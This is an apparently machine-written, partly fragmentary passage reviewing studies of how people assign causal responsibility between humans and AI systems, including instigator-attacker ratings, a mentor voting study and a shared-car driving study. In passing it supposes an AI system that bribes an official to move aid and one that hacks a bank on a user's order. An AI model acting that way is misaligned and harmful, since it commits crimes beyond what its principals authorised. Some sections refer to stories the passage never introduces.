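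Judgements about two people differ from judgements about a person and an AI system. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 people about a man who instructs another man to attack a woman, who dies of her injuries. Participants gave the attacker a causal rating of 90 and the instigator 75. But in Carro and Lagnado's story, where an AI system obeys a user's explicit order to hack the bank, the user scored higher than the AI system.

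In another of Cheung and colleagues' experiments, with 136 people, the gap between the instigator's and the attacker's causal ratings depended on what the instigator wanted. If he had asked only for the victim to be roughed up, he scored 80 and the attacker 95. If he had wanted her dead, which was the outcome, participants rated him about as much of a cause as the attacker, with scores of 89 and 92 that did not differ significantly. The attacker's own intention did not affect the comparison.

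This resembles the legal rule on intervening acts, under which a later person's free, deliberate and informed act can break the chain of causation between the first person and the harm. One important test is whether the first person could have foreseen the later act. A director who asks for aid to the north can foresee that money will go there, but perhaps not that the AI system will bribe an official to get it through.

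Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, studied a case closer to the suggested region. Fifty people read about club votes in which mentors advised some of the other members, who followed the advice 70% of the time. They rated each person's responsibility from 0 to 10. Mentors averaged 8.3, the members they advised 7.1 and members who voted independently 7.3, although each had cast one vote. Mentors averaged 8.5 when everyone they advised followed the advice and 7.9 when nobody did.

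People therefore give extra responsibility to those who influence others. But Hu and colleagues found a similar result in a toy made of gears. Gears that could drive others scored 8.4, the gears they drove scored 7.2, and independent gears scored 6.7. Gears have no goals, so the higher score of the driving gears must come from their influence, not from choosing a goal.

### A late arrival at work

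In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024) gave a person and an AI system the same goal, which removed the question of who chose it. They share a car and have to reach the person's workplace in time. The person knows which roads are closed, and the AI system knows where traffic is heavy. At some point the AI system asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decides. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys, in all of which the car arrived late, and rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 100.

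The model predicted the person's responsibility from two quantities. E is how much one would have expected her to make the opposite decision, given what she knew. S is the probability that they would have arrived on time if she had. The prediction is

responsibility = a + bE + cS + dES

where a, b, c and d are numbers fitted to the ratings. For the AI system, the model used the chance of arriving on time if the system had not driven at all, together with whatever responsibility the person did not bear.

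The model's predictions for the person correlated with the average ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simple count of how long she had been driving. For the AI system, the count correlated at 0.96 and the model at 0.64, although the AI system's ratings varied little between journeys. Participants seem to have judged the person largely by what she could have done differently and the AI system by how much of the driving it did.

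Some pairs of journeys had identical events but differed in whether the opposite decision would have succeeded. Participants rated the person about 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded, but the uncertainty range ran from just below zero to about 14. The full model best predicted ratings of the person's responsibility overall, but participants varied widely. Time at the wheel was the best predictor for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model was best for only three.

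### What ratings can test

Ratings like these can show whether a measure fits ordinary judgement. In the bank stories, the degree of responsibility fits poorly. The theft needed both the request and the hacking in the first two stories, so both parties score 1 in each, but participants' ratings changed sharply between them. The information view fits better when only the choice of means moves to the AI system, because credit moves with it. When the system also chooses the goal, the user determines almost nothing and his share should drop close to zero, but participants still rated him 48.

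A measure that closely matched people's judgments would help a company predict whom customers will hold responsible, or help a lawyer prepare for a jury. It might also help show what people ordinarily mean by "contribution". If a measure gave zero to someone whom almost everybody regards as the main contributor, its defenders would have to explain why.

However, a good fit can't show that the measure is correct, because matching the ratings perfectly would mean reproducing effects that a measure of contribution may have good reason to ignore. Swapping a person and an AI system changed the ratings even when both gave the same instruction. Describing the AI system in more detail halved the user's rating. Wang and colleagues designed their method to rule out that second kind of change, because they held that adding detail about part of a system should not alter the credit given to causes further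 upstream.

The answers also depend on what researchers ask. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, separates moral blame from financial responsibility. It cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. It also cites conflicting results about cars. In one study, people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, but in another they blamed automated drivers more.

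*Causal Shapley Values* illustrates the risk of using people's ratings to choose a formula. It mentions evidence that people assign credit and blame to the root cause first, and says root-cause weighting seems closer to this. But participants in Cheung and colleagues' study rated the attacker above the instigator, so the same reasoning applied to their results would favour the opposite weighting.

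A court that wants the public to accept its decisions may have good reason to consider how people react to a human or an AI defendant, but an engineer deciding which part of a system to change does not. If an AI system replaced the director and gave the same instructions in every circumstance, the aid would depend on those instructions as it did before.
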